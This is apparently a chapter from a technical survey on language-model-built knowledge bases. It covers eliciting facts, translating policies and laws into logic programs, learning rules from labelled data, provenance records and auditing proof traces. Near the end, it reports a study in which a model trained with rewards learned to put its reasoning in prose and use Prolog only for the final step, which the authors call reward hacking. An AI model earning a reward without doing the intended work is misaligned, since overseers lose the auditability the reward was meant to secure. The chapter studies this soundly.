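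Reviewing a whole knowledge base soon becomes the largest expense. Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that a crawl with 25,000 facts costs about $10 in model calls. At two minutes per fact, an expert would need 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to read them all. For comparison, Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for knowledge bases built by hand. At that rate, 25,000 facts would cost $50,000 to $150,000.

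A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose that two experts independently read the same 1,000 facts. One finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second expert found 18 of the first one's 30 errors, which suggests that this expert catches about 60% of them. The 24 errors are then about 60% of the total, so there are roughly

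24 / 0.6 = 40 errors

Together the experts found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 of them, which leaves about four. This estimate assumes that the experts miss errors independently. But both experts are likely to miss a very plausible error, just as two language models do, so more than four probably remain.

Double review of everything would take 1,666 hours in the example above. It makes more sense to reserve it for the facts and rules that could do the most harm if wrong, such as those used to decide whether a patient can safely take a drug.

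## Taking rules from documents or labelled examples instead

A reviewer who checks an elicited statement first has to find a source for it. In many domains the source already exists as a law, a contract or a set of instructions, so it makes little sense to rely on a model's memory of the text. The wrong citations that Manrique and colleagues found show how unreliable that memory can be.

A model's memory is also a poor source of rules when a builder has labelled examples to test them on. For example, a bank whose staff have already sorted thousands of customer messages can measure how well a proposed rule sorts them. With either documents or labelled examples, the model only has to translate a text or propose a rule, and somebody can compare the rule with the original clause or run it on the data.

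### Policies as logic programs

A system from IBM answers questions about written policies, such as what an airline passenger has to pay for luggage. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, describe five steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the policy and writes an answer set program with its rules and exceptions. It also writes a schema, which lists the facts that the program needs about each case, such as the route and the weight of each bag. This happens once per policy.
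2. For each question, a second model receives the question and the schema, but not the policy. It returns the facts of the case in JSON.
3. A conversion program turns these facts into logic.
4. The solver clingo combines the facts with the rules and computes the answer sets.
5. Another conversion program turns the result into a decision, such as a total in dollars.

Nair and colleagues compared this with the usual method of putting the whole policy into the prompt. They tested four open models on airline fees, income tax, the salary rules of the NBA basketball league and a workplace conduct policy, with 216 to 300 questions on each. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. The table covers the largest and the smallest model, and gives the better of two prompts where there were two:

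| Policy | GPT-OSS 120B, prompt only | GPT-OSS 120B with solver | Granite 8B, prompt only | Granite 8B with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 38% | 100% | 1% | 61% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| NBA salaries | 25% | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% | 96% | 93% |

The solver also made the answers more stable. When the researchers reworded each airline question in six ways, for example by adding distracting details or a frustrated tone, GPT-OSS still got 98% right with the solver. Without it, accuracy fell from 38% to 27%.

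The comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage. In the three domains that need calculation, the prompted models' responses averaged between 25 and 67 tokens, so they showed almost no working for calculations that can be long. Models allowed to write out their working might do much better. Nair and colleagues did not run their own comparison with models that write ordinary program code instead of logic. They quote airline scores of 0% to 44% for those models from other papers.

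The solver version used a tenth of the tokens per airline question, because the policy stays out of the prompt. The saving was smaller for tax, and for the short conduct policy the solver version used nearly twice as many tokens. It didn't improve accuracy on the conduct policy either. That policy has simple rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol, and the hard part is deciding whether a message describes a breach, which the model has to do with or without a solver.

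### Telling wrong rules from misread facts

All four models used the same translated rules. GPT-OSS answered all 300 airline questions correctly, so the rules were right for those cases. The 39% of questions that Granite got wrong must therefore come from misread facts.

In the tax cases, by contrast, the rules or the schema are probably missing something. All four models scored 31%, with identical scores at each level of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%), and models of such different ability are unlikely to misread the same share of cases. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have known gaps, but they don't list them.

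The reported examples of misread facts are mundane. Granite recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, so the fee came out at $2,249 instead of $2,314. It copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final tax figure by $1,956. It also flagged a reminder that vaping before meetings is against the rules as an admission of vaping. In each case the solver applied the rules correctly to a false fact. A proof trace would contain that fact, but a reader would have to check the original question to see that it was false.

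Using the translated rules, clingo found two or three answer sets for 94 of the 300 airline questions, because the program didn't specify which of a passenger's bags was the free one. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result. That choice is sensible, but an auditor should be able to distinguish it from the rules the airline wrote.

### What translation can change

In an earlier study, *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models* (2024), Billi, Pisano and Sanchi used GPT-4o to add rules to Facilex, an existing Prolog expert system for cross-border criminal cases in the European Union. They gave the model some of the system's rules as examples and asked it to translate an article of the law on the European Arrest Warrant, using only facts already represented in the system. The model then listed possible problems with its own rules,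 a knowledge engineer picked the real ones, and the model revised the rules to fix them.

All the rules ran, and 23 of the 27 conditions that GPT-4o wrote matched the expert's version. The differences included redundant conditions and negative conditions in place of positive ones. However, one condition that the expert considered redundant is in the law. Article 4(6) lets a country refuse to hand over a convicted person who lives there if it undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. The expert left out the undertaking because people in the field take it for granted, but GPT-4o included it. GPT-4o's version is closer to the text here, so a difference from an expert's encoding isn't always an error.

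The revision made this condition worse. GPT-4o decided that its predicate for the undertaking was unclear and replaced it with one that ends in this line:

```
member(Offence, [offence1, offence2, offence3]).
```

According to a comment, the engineer should fill in the real offences. The article doesn't list them, and until somebody does, the condition fails for every real offence, so the country can never refuse.

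Billi and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate a court judgment about when a person counts as "staying" in a country. The judgment calls for an overall assessment of factors such as the length of the stay and the person's family and economic ties. GPT-4o's rule requires both family ties and economic ties, so someone with a steady job but no relatives in the country would not count as staying. The researchers rated the accuracy of these rules as strong, but this one doesn't weigh the factors together as the judgment requires.

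Such changes are easier to find if every rule is labelled with the number of the clause it came from. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, labelled rules this way for CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. OpenAI's o1 translated the regulations, and a solver checked whether the reasons given in official notices could justify the decisions. If the reasons could not, the solver returned the clauses involved in the conflict.

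On 50 real appeal cases and 50 copies with the decision reversed, the solver's verdict was right at least 90% of the time in every category. This was an easy test, since a notice that says an applicant earns too much obviously can't justify an approval. The test included no notices with subtle legal errors.

The clause number also lets a reader find faults in the translation. Under one rule, which cites section 63-409.111, an applicant is ineligible if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size. The hearing decision in the same example gives two limits for a single person, $1,354 and, for people with a special status, $2,082. It also mentions exceptions to the income test, including households with an elderly or disabled member. The printed rule omits both the status and the exceptions. The applicant earned $2,678, over both limits, so the omission made no difference to that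 case.

### Rules written by people, facts read by a model

Because translation can introduce errors, some builders write the rules themselves and use the model only to read the cases. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on three yes-or-no tasks:

- **Law:** whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, meaning a statement made out of court that someone presents to prove that what it says is true.
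- **Science:** whether a text describes a method being applied to a particular task.
- **Medicine:** whether a claim about who may join a clinical trial follows from the trial's criteria.

For each case, the model first identifies the relevant items, such as the statement and the disputed issue. It then decides whether each condition of the rule holds and gives a reason. A reasoning program for the web ontology language OWL then applies the rule. The researchers ran 94 cases per task through 11 models and compared the results with those from ordinary prompts containing a few solved examples. In a third version, the model followed the same steps but also made the final decision itself.

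They scored the answers with F1, which combines the precision and recall of the "yes" answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | Prompt with examples | Separate steps, reasoner decides | Separate steps, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 73.2% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Use of a method | 81.7% | 88.9% | 80.4% |
| Trial eligibility | 70.8% | 74.4% | 54.5% |

The reasoner helped on average, but the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2 rose from 72.9% to 93.5% on the science task, while Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from 74.4% to 58.3% on hearsay. The number of conditions the model had to judge also mattered. When Sadowski and Chudziak added the opposite of some conditions, such as "in court" beside "out of court", the overall average fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

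For trial eligibility, the 20-point gap between the last two columns suggests that the extra model call at the end hurt performance, rather than that the logic helped much. The rule for that task mainly depends on one condition, whether the claim follows from the criteria. The model does all the medical reasoning when it judges that condition, which leaves the reasoner almost nothing to do.

Sadowski and Chudziak also report that their method failed at diagnosing respiratory infections, with an F1 of 14.5%, compared with 97.9% for a prompt with examples. The model identified the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms can fit several diseases, and the diagnostic criteria don't determine which one a patient has.

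### Exceptions to exceptions

A logic engine should have its clearest advantage where exceptions have exceptions of their own. Simpson and colleagues built a benchmark of 225 such cases and simpler ones. They cover two requirements for British citizenship, an invented law on spacecraft crews and an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The flight requirement for spacecraft crews would look like this in Prolog:

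```
meets_flight_rule(P) :- hours(P, H), H >= 500, has_licence(P).
meets_flight_rule(P) :- age(P, A), A >= 60, \+ orbital_mission(P).
meets_flight_rule(P) :- hours(P, H), H >= 1000.
```

Crew members need 500 hours and a licence. People over 60 are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

The leading models made no mistakes on the two citizenship requirements. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 also got all 68 spacecraft cases right, but Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62. Both Claude models rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence every time, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. When the researchers ran each of the seven cases Opus had failed ten times, it got all 70 attempts wrong, so taking a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

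A more explicit prompt told Opus to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now accepted 20 people who didn't qualify, and its total score dropped from 61 to 44.

### One model name, two sets of answers

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the tests in April with the same prompts and model names, some of the scores had changed:

| Model and test | March 2026 | April 2026 |
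|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spacecraft | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, spacecraft | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5.4, insurance | 56 of 58 | 58 of 58 |

No one had announced new versions of these models. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn GPT-5.3, so nobody could repeat that model's test at all.

The changes for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 involve two cases each and could be chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain the change for Opus, which had failed the same seven cases 70 times. The most natural explanation is an unannounced change to the model. A difference in the test software is still conceivable, since the researchers had already corrected one result and withdrawn another that they attribute to software faults.

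This silent drift is a problem for anyone who tests a model once and then relies on the result. Stored rules don't change unless somebody edits them. But if a model still reads the facts of each case, drift can affect that step, so the builder should rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly.

### Why the engine scored 100%

The rule engine in this benchmark got all 225 cases right. The authors' company develops the engine, so they have a commercial interest in this result. They acknowledge that the benchmark takes its correct answers from the same encoded rules that the engine runs, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed.

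Suppose the person who encoded the spacecraft law had written `H > 1000` by mistake. The engine would reject the 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours, and the answer key would list the rejection as correct. The engine would still score 100%, and a model that applied the law correctly would lose a point.

The benchmark also leaves out the two steps where the other studies found errors. Models did not write its rules, and the facts of each case were supplied as ready-made values, not extracted from text. The lead author wrote the construction cases, and no insurance professional has checked them.

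For a harder test, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 new insurance cases and justified each expected answer in prose before running the engine. The engine got all 20 right, as did GPT-5.4 when set to reason briefly. Three other model configurations got 18 or 19.

Their most informative test uses LegalBench, a public collection of 162 legal tasks by other authors. For nine of these, a model wrote rules from the official task description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the facts of each case, and the engine decided. The researchers chose three of the tasks because their rules combine several conditions, and drew the other six at random:

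| Tasks | Rules and engine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen tasks, 99 cases | 97% | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Six random tasks, 850 cases | 94.6% | 93.6% | 93.1% | 59.5% |

On the random tasks, the engine's lead over the Claude models could be due to chance (p = 0.24 for Sonnet and 0.053 for Opus). GPT-5.4's low score comes largely from the format of the prompt. On one task it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions, and its accuracy rose from 54% to 93% when the researchers removed the solved examples from the prompt. The engine still scored slightly higher on that task, at 97%.

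The lead is larger on the three chosen tasks, which fits the idea that an engine helps most when a rule has several parts. But the researchers saw those test cases while adjusting the rules, so the 97% is probably somewhat too high.

### Rules from labelled examples

Where no text settles the answer, as with the respiratory infections, a builder may still have cases with known outcomes. RuleChef, a free program from July 2026, has a model propose rules for such data and tests them automatically. In the experiments by Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026), in *RuleChef*, the rules are regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, and not logic rules. One of them finds court case numbers by looking for "no." followed by digits, a slash and more digits. The same cycle of proposing and testing would also work for if-then rules:

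1. The program sets aside a fifth of the labelled examples, which the model never sees.
2. The model reads a description of the task and some of the remaining examples, and writes a first set of rules.
3. The program runs the rules, sorts the failures into types such as missed names and false matches, and shows the model a sample of each.
4. The model proposes changes, and the program runs the changed rules on the held-out examples. It keeps a change if F1 does not fall or if precision rises.
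5. At the end, the program removes any rule that the set can do without.

Kovács and colleagues write that the fourth step accepts a change only if it improves quality. The actual condition also allows changes that make no difference and changes that raise precision but lower F1.

The held-out examples make a large difference. The researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 write rules for finding personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights:

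| Method | F1 for dates, quantities and codes | F1 for people, places and other types |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for a full set of rules | 74.2% | 7.4% |
| Repeated changes, all accepted | 63.2% | 38.2% |
| Repeated changes, tested on held-out examples | 83.5% | 44.4% |

Without the test, the model wrote patterns that fitted the failures it had just seen and damaged rules that had worked. The figures come from single runs, and repeated runs of some setups varied by about 3 points.

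The rules beat direct prompting of the same model on dates, quantities and codes, which have a regular form. They did worse on people and places, where prompting reached an F1 of 57.4%. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per text, while the model took about 1.5 seconds.

On a second task, sorting bank customers' questions, direct prompting had 98% precision and recall. The 126 rules had almost the same precision, 97.6%, but only 61% recall, because more than a third of the questions matched no rule. A bank could use the rules where they match and send the remaining questions to the model, but the model's answers would have no readable rule behind them.

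A person can also correct a readable rule directly. One rule for quantities kept matching case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers told the model in one sentence not to match such patterns, and the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7% to 35.6% in a 92-second repair round. The score for another type, which they had not mentioned, fell by 2.7 points, so rerunning all the tests after a repair is worthwhile.

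Scores on held-out data have two weaknesses that matter for an expert system. First, the labels record what people decided, which may have been wrong. If a hospital's physicians often prescribed antibiotics for viral infections, the rule with the best score would recommend them too. Second, rare exceptions hardly affect the score. Suppose 3 of 1,000 patient records involve a penicillin allergy, and the program holds out a fifth of the records at random. The chance that none of the three is held out is about 0.8³ = 51%. The allergy rule would then seem useless, and the last step of the procedure would delete it.

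### Choosing a source

| | Model's memory | Document | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a checker can compare a rule with | Whatever sources the checker finds | The clause it came from | Its results on held-out cases |
| What tends to get lost | Knowledge that nobody wrote down | Discretion, and whatever the text leaves unsaid | The reasons for a decision, and rare exceptions |
| Where errors remain | False, outdated or missing statements | Mistranslated or missing clauses, and faults in the text itself | Wrong labels, and rules that fit only the sample |

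The sources can complement each other in one knowledge base. For a system that recommends antibiotics, the rules about allergies and pregnancy should come from the official prescribing information, because a mistake could be fatal and reviewers can check each rule against a passage in the text. Patient records can show which symptoms make a bacterial infection likely. The model's memory is still useful for drawing up the vocabulary and suggesting exceptions to look for in the documents.

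Whichever of the three sources the rules come from, a model that reads the case can misread its facts. Small error rates add up as they do in chains of rules, so a decision that depends on ten facts is much more likely to include a misread one than a decision that depends on two. The British Nationality Act program avoided this problem by having its user enter each fact. In a current system, the model can fill in the facts and the user can confirm them before the engine runs, which takes little time if the schema is short.

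## What an audit of the knowledge base can show

Somebody may dispute the system's answer even when the facts of the case are right. An audit then has to establish which statements produced the answer, which of them is wrong, and which earlier decisions contain the same error.

### A disputed reprint

Suppose that a European publisher uses an elicited knowledge base to decide which old books it can reprint without permission. In the European Union, copyright in a book generally lasts until the end of the 70th year after the author's death. The model supplied a rule for this, along with facts about books and authors:

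```
written_by(principia_mathematica, whitehead).          % F1
written_by(principia_mathematica, russell).            % F2
died(whitehead, 1947).                                 % F3
died(russell, 1970).                                   % F4
free_to_reprint(Work, Now) :-                          % R1
    written_by(Work, Author), died(Author, Year), Now > Year + 70.
```

The query `?- free_to_reprint(principia_mathematica, 2026).` returns `true`, so the publisher announces a new edition. The owner of Bertrand Russell's rights objects, and an auditor prints the proof trace:

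1. R1 applies to *Principia Mathematica*, with `Now` set to 2026.
2. By F1, Whitehead is an author of the book.
3. By F3, Whitehead died in 1947.
4. 2026 is greater than 1947 + 70 = 2017, so the book is free to reprint.

Both facts are true and the arithmetic is correct, but Russell's absence from the trace points to the error. R1 needs only one author who died long enough ago, so the engine stopped when it found Whitehead. But for a jointly written book, the 70 years run from the death of the last surviving author, so *Principia Mathematica* stays in copyright until the end of 2040. The trace narrowed the search to three lines, but the auditor still had to know the law on joint authorship to see which one was wrong.

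### Repairing the rule

The auditor's first repair makes a book protected if any of its authors died within the last 70 years:

```
protected(Work, Now) :-
    written_by(Work, Author), died(Author, Year), Now =< Year + 70.
free_to_reprint(Work, Now) :-
    written_by(Work, _), \+ protected(Work, Now).
```

The underscore stands for any value. These rules give the right answer for *Principia Mathematica*, but before adopting them the auditor reruns the publisher's other decisions from 2026:

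| Book | Authors' deaths | R1 | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Communist Manifesto* | 1883, 1895 | Free | Free | Free |
| *Animal Farm* | 1950 | Free | Free | Free |
| *Principia Mathematica* | 1947, 1970 | Free | Not free | Not free |
| *The Evolution of Physics* | 1955, 1968 | Free | Not free | Not free |
| *The Problems of Philosophy* | 1970 | Not free | Not free | Not free |
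| *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* | Author living | Not free | Free | Not free |

The first repair changes three decisions. It corrects the one in dispute and another that nobody had noticed, about a book by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld. But it also frees *Harry Potter*. J. K. Rowling is alive, so the file has no date of death for her, and the engine can't derive that her book is protected. The second repair instead requires the copyright term to have run out for every author:

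```
expired(Author, Now) :- died(Author, Year), Now > Year + 70.
blocked(Work, Now) :- written_by(Work, Author), \+ expired(Author, Now).
free_to_reprint(Work, Now) :- written_by(Work, _), \+ blocked(Work, Now).
```

A missing date of death now prevents a reprint, but a missing author could still wrongly allow one. If the model had left out F2, the rules would again allow a reprint of *Principia Mathematica*, so someone has to check that the list of authors is complete.

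The auditor had to rerun all the decisions, including those without R1 in their proof traces. The original decision on *Harry Potter* had no proof trace, because Prolog returns "no" when every attempt at a proof fails.

A faulty rule in a trace doesn't make the conclusion false, either. The publisher relied on R1 to conclude that *Animal Farm* is free to reprint, which is true. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla make the same distinction for welfare notices. If the reasons in a notice can't justify the decision, the explanation has failed, but the decision may still be right.

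### What the publisher gains

First, the publisher can reproduce an answer from February by loading the version of the file it used then and running the same query, whereas a model behind an online service may have changed without notice. If each log entry also records the version number, the publisher can list every decision it made while R1 was in force.

Repairs are also local. The auditor replaced one rule and left the facts unchanged. *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a neural network, where correcting one error usually means retraining and risks damaging other knowledge. The comparison slightly overstates logic's advantage, since people can also correct a model's answers by adding information to the prompt. Editing one rule can also affect distant parts of the knowledge base, as the *Harry Potter* example shows.

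Finally, the publisher can assign responsibility. Unlike a parameter in a neural network, R1 can have an editor who approved it, and if the records name that editor, the publisher can ask what they checked.

Guo and colleagues say that an auditable system must be able to trace a decision, correct a fault, and verify a property, which means proving that it holds for every possible input. Tracing and correction were enough to settle the dispute over Russell. A useful property to verify here would be that no book is free while any listed author's term is still running. R1 violates this property, so verification would have exposed the fault before anyone objected, if somebody had thought of joint authors and written the property down.

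### Approving a rule before it takes effect

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model can propose changes to a knowledge base, but a user must approve them. Its largest example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American lawsuit over the ownership of a baseball. One default rule concludes that Popov had full control of the ball because he testified that he did. Another rule blocks that inference because his testimony was inconsistent. An engine works out which conclusions hold despite such conflicts.

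When a user describes a new rule in English, the tool handles it in this order:

1. The model translates the description into a formal rule, using existing names where possible.
2. A program checks the form of the proposal, for example for missing or clashing names. If it finds a problem, it returns the proposal to the model, which has three attempts in total.
3. A second call to a model looks for differences between the request and the formal rule. Its comments are only advice.
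4. The user sees the rule both as an English sentence and in formal notation, and then applies, revises or cancels it.
5. If the user applies the rule, the engine recomputes all the conclusions.

The tool also previews the effect of switching existing rules or assumptions on or off before the user confirms the change. In the baseball case, the conclusion that the two men should share the proceeds equally is absent, and the preview shows that switching on a principle of equity would make it undecided. A similar preview would have shown the auditor in advance that *Harry Potter* would become free.

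The English sentences come from fixed templates and a glossary that describes each name, so no model rewrites a rule each time it appears. But the model writes the glossary entries for any new names it introduces. If an entry is misleading, a user who reads only the English version could approve a faulty rule.

Bowers and colleagues did not measure how often users approve faulty rules. AI agents can connect to their tool and apply proposals themselves, so the record of an approval has to show whether a person or an agent approved the rule.

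### What to record about each statement

Garrido-Merchán and Puente's files store the model's explanation of a relation as a comment beside it. This may help readers understand the statement, but it is not a source. Suppose the model had said that Russell died in 1950, and explained that he died in the year he won the Nobel Prize. The explanation sounds informed because he did win the prize in 1950, but he died in 1970. The model produced the date and the explanation from the same memory, so both need checking.

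A provenance record describes where a statement came from and who checked it. For the faulty rule R1, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for R1 | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider's full name for the version | Find other statements from the same model |
| Prompt | "When does copyright expire after the author's death?" | See whether the wording invited the error |
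| Date | 3 February 2026 | Identify the law in force and the decisions affected |
| Source | None | Show that nobody had compared the rule with the law |
| Reviewer | The editor's name, with the note "read, seems right" | Find out what the approval was based on |

The prompt mentions "the author" in the singular, which may be why the model left out joint authors. The auditor can search for other rules that came from prompts with the same wording. Storing the model's complete reply also helps, because the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. The source for the corrected rules would be the passage on joint authorship in the EU's copyright directive. The old record should stay in the file's history, since it explains the earlier decisions.

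The website for GPTKB 2.0, the large knowledge base elicited from GPT-5.1, shows how the crawl reached each entity and how the model decided which names refer to it. For example, the name "The Big Apple" came from a triple that contrasts it with the Emerald City. A reader can open the prompt in which the model matched the name to New York City and see the other candidates.

Hu and colleagues use "provenance" in different senses in their two papers. They write in the paper about the website that "every fact carries provenance", but list the lack of provenance for individual triples as a limitation in the paper about the method. A reader can trace how the name "The Big Apple" entered the knowledge base and why the program linked it to New York, but the knowledge base contains no evidence that any triple about New York is true.

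### What the knowledge base shows about the model

The proof trace fully explains how the engine reached its conclusion, because it lists the exact steps the engine took. The knowledge base, however, records only the language model's outputs for particular prompts and doesn't describe how the model computes its answers.

Giordano and Razniewski call what a model outputs in response to an open prompt *stated knowledge*. A different prompt can produce different output, and so can a second run of the same crawl, as they found with ancient Babylon.

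In *Epistemic Twins*, Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose building large collections of such statements to study models. An *epistemic twin* is a human-readable, symbolic approximation of a model's knowledge or beliefs. They contrast it with benchmarks, which test a model on tasks chosen in advance, and with research that traces outputs back to particular weights. Both methods require the researcher to know what to look for. With a twin, a researcher can search the whole collection for patterns nobody had predicted.

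GPTKB 2.0 resembles GPT-5.1 less closely than Hu and colleagues suggest by calling it an "epistemic twin" of that model. They used a different model, GPT-5-mini, to identify which objects were entities and which names belonged together, so some features of the knowledge base come from GPT-5-mini and the surrounding software. The crawl also covers only part of the statements GPT-5.1 could generate.

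A twin and an expert system have conflicting aims when the model is wrong. If the model gives 1950 for Russell's death, a faithful twin has to keep that date, but an expert system should contain the correct one, 1970. Even a sensible rule can make a twin less faithful. For example, a symmetry rule for marriages adds many true statements, but the model often fails to give these when prompted. Anyone who wants both a twin and an expert system should keep the model's original replies in one file and the corrected statements in another.

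### Rules about the network itself

Arithmetic is a good example of the difference between what a model can state and how it works. A model can describe the school method for adding two numbers, starting with the units and carrying into the tens. But according to 2024 research by Nikankin and colleagues, the models they studied get the right answer from the combined effect of many neurons, rather than from a general procedure like this one. Each neuron responds to a narrow pattern, such as a number ending in 0 or a result in a certain range, and makes some answers a little more likely.

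Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, present a method called MechaRule that looks for rules about such neurons. By "neuron" they mean one of the numbers that a layer of the network passes on. The method has four stages:

1. **Describe the successes.** A program collects the model's right and wrong answers. Another language model suggests features that may separate them, such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and the program combines these into if-then rules.
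2. **Narrow the search.** The program selects representative problems and uses a quick estimate to shortlist neurons that may matter.
3. **Switch neurons off.** The program replaces the values of a whole group of neurons with their averages and checks whether the model's answers change. If enough of them do, it splits the group in half and tests each half, until it reaches single neurons.
4. **Write a rule for each neuron.** The rule predicts which answers will change when that neuron is off. The program then tests the rule on problems it has not used before.

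A finished rule might be that switching off a certain neuron changes the answer if the first number is divisible by 3 and the result is between 175 and 200. This rule would be useless in an expert system because it describes the network, not arithmetic. But the researchers can test it by experiment, which provides a kind of evidence that prompting the model can't.

Sovrano and colleagues tested three models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers below 300:

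| Model | Correct answers | Influential neurons found | Neurons with a rule that passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

A rule passed if its predictions correlated at 0.70 or higher with the actual changes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. About half of the neurons in the table have such a rule, but only 399 of 1,749 (23%) do when a second task is included. Most of the influential neurons therefore have no reliable description in terms of the features the researchers used.

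For every correct answer, the researchers found at least one neuron whose removal made it wrong. For 72.8% of the wrong answers in Qwen2-7B, they also found a single neuron whose removal corrected the answer. Different errors require different neurons, and removing a neuron can spoil other answers, so these corrections don't imply an equal gain in the model's accuracy.

The search needed about 2% as many experiments as testing every neuron. Where the researchers also tested every neuron, the search found 129 of the 133 with the strongest effects, but only 791 of all 1,198 influential ones. The rules from the first stage helped but were not essential. The search led to 399 successful neuron rules with them, 342 when the program instead grouped problems by their representation inside the network, and 124 with deliberately false rules.

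Sovrano and colleagues stress that a successful rule is "not proof that the underlying mechanism is uniquely symbolic". The rule predicts when a neuron matters but doesn't explain how the network gets from the question to the answer. The largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the results may not carry over to current models. Still, such a rule is much stronger evidence of how a network works than a rule the model generates about a topic.

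### When the reasoning stays outside the program

A proof trace is only useful if the program does the reasoning. In some systems, a model writes a new program for each question, and it may work out most of the answer in prose first. The program then contains only the last calculation. Take the question of how many eggs are left if a shop has three boxes of 12 and five eggs break. Both of these programs give 31:

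```
% Program A
solve(X) :- {X = 36 - 5}.

% Program B
boxes(3).
eggs_per_box(12).
broken(5).
solve(X) :- boxes(B), eggs_per_box(E), broken(K), {X = B * E - K}.
```

The curly brackets mark an arithmetic constraint. An auditor of program A can't see where the 36 came from. The model's written reasoning may explain it, but such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) studied which kind of program a model learns to write. They used rewards to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 1,750 school arithmetic problems. The basic reward was for correct answers in the right format with some Prolog syntax, regardless of how much of the reasoning was in Prolog. They then tested the model on 375 other problems and counted a program as structured if it had at least one arithmetic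 constraint and at least one predicate besides `solve`.

With the basic reward, the most accurate setup got 89.87% of the problems right, but only 1.60% of its programs were structured. The model had learned to reason in prose and use Prolog only for the final step. Mellgren and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. They compare this with a setup that got 73.60% of the problems right and wrote structured programs 92.53% of the time, and conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and auditability.

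The two setups also had different prompts, so the 16-point gap isn't entirely due to the reward. In the second setup, the prompt told the model to define a named predicate for every number. With that prompt, 94.67% of the programs were structured even under the basic reward. A fairer comparison keeps the prompt the same and changes only the reward. The table compares the basic reward with one that also favoured structured programs and penalized those that simply contained the answer:

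| Prompt and number of attempts | Correct, basic reward | Structured, basic reward | Correct, structure rewarded | Structured, structure rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout, one attempt | 85.3% | 1.1% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| Fixed layout, up to 20 attempts | 89.9% | 1.6% | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Self-review, one attempt | 74.4% | 0.8% | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| Self-review, up to 20 attempts | 88.5% | 1.3% | 87.7% | 91.5% |

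With several attempts, the system kept the first program that returned a number, whether or not the number was correct. The loss of accuracy from using structured programs ranged from 21 percentage points in the first row to less than one in the last. Structured programs can therefore be almost as accurate as the others, at least on simple problems.

However, a program with one extra predicate and one constraint passes the test for structure even if the model did half of the work in prose. The programs in the last row also scored only 26 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the reference solutions, compared with 62 for the setup with a named predicate for every number, so they may be harder to read. The study covers one small model and school arithmetic, and larger models may well lose less accuracy. But anyone who trains or selects a model only by its answers should check how much of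 the reasoning is in the program.

### How much a person can inspect

An auditor can easily read a four-step proof trace, but nobody can read a whole large knowledge base. At two minutes per triple, one person working full-time would need about 640 years to check the 38.4 million triples in GPTKB 2.0. Even small systems become complicated when rules conflict. The baseball case has only 38 rules, 19 facts and 20 assumptions, but the engine builds 77 arguments from them, with 24 attacks between arguments. ABDA-NL keeps its explanations short by showing only the counter-arguments that can affect the result.

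Unclear predicates are a problem even in a short trace. GPTKB 2.0 has a relation called `adjacentTimeZoneWest`, and the name alone doesn't reveal which of the two time zones is the western one. A more serious case is a predicate that contains the whole decision:

```
free_to_reprint(Work, _) :- rights_cleared(Work).
```

If a language model decides whether `rights_cleared` is true, the trace has only two lines, and neither would help the auditor discover that the model had overlooked Russell. The clinical-trial rule that Sadowski and Chudziak tested had the same weakness. Splitting a condition like this into smaller questions, such as who wrote the book and when each author died, makes the trace informative but also gives the model more facts to misread.

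A reviewer can't check every statement, but the log of past decisions can help them choose where to start. A program can count how often each statement appears in the proof traces, and the reviewer can check the most frequent ones first. But a statement that never appears may matter just as much. Before the audit, no trace included the fact that Russell was an author of *Principia Mathematica*, because R1 had allowed the engine to ignore it.
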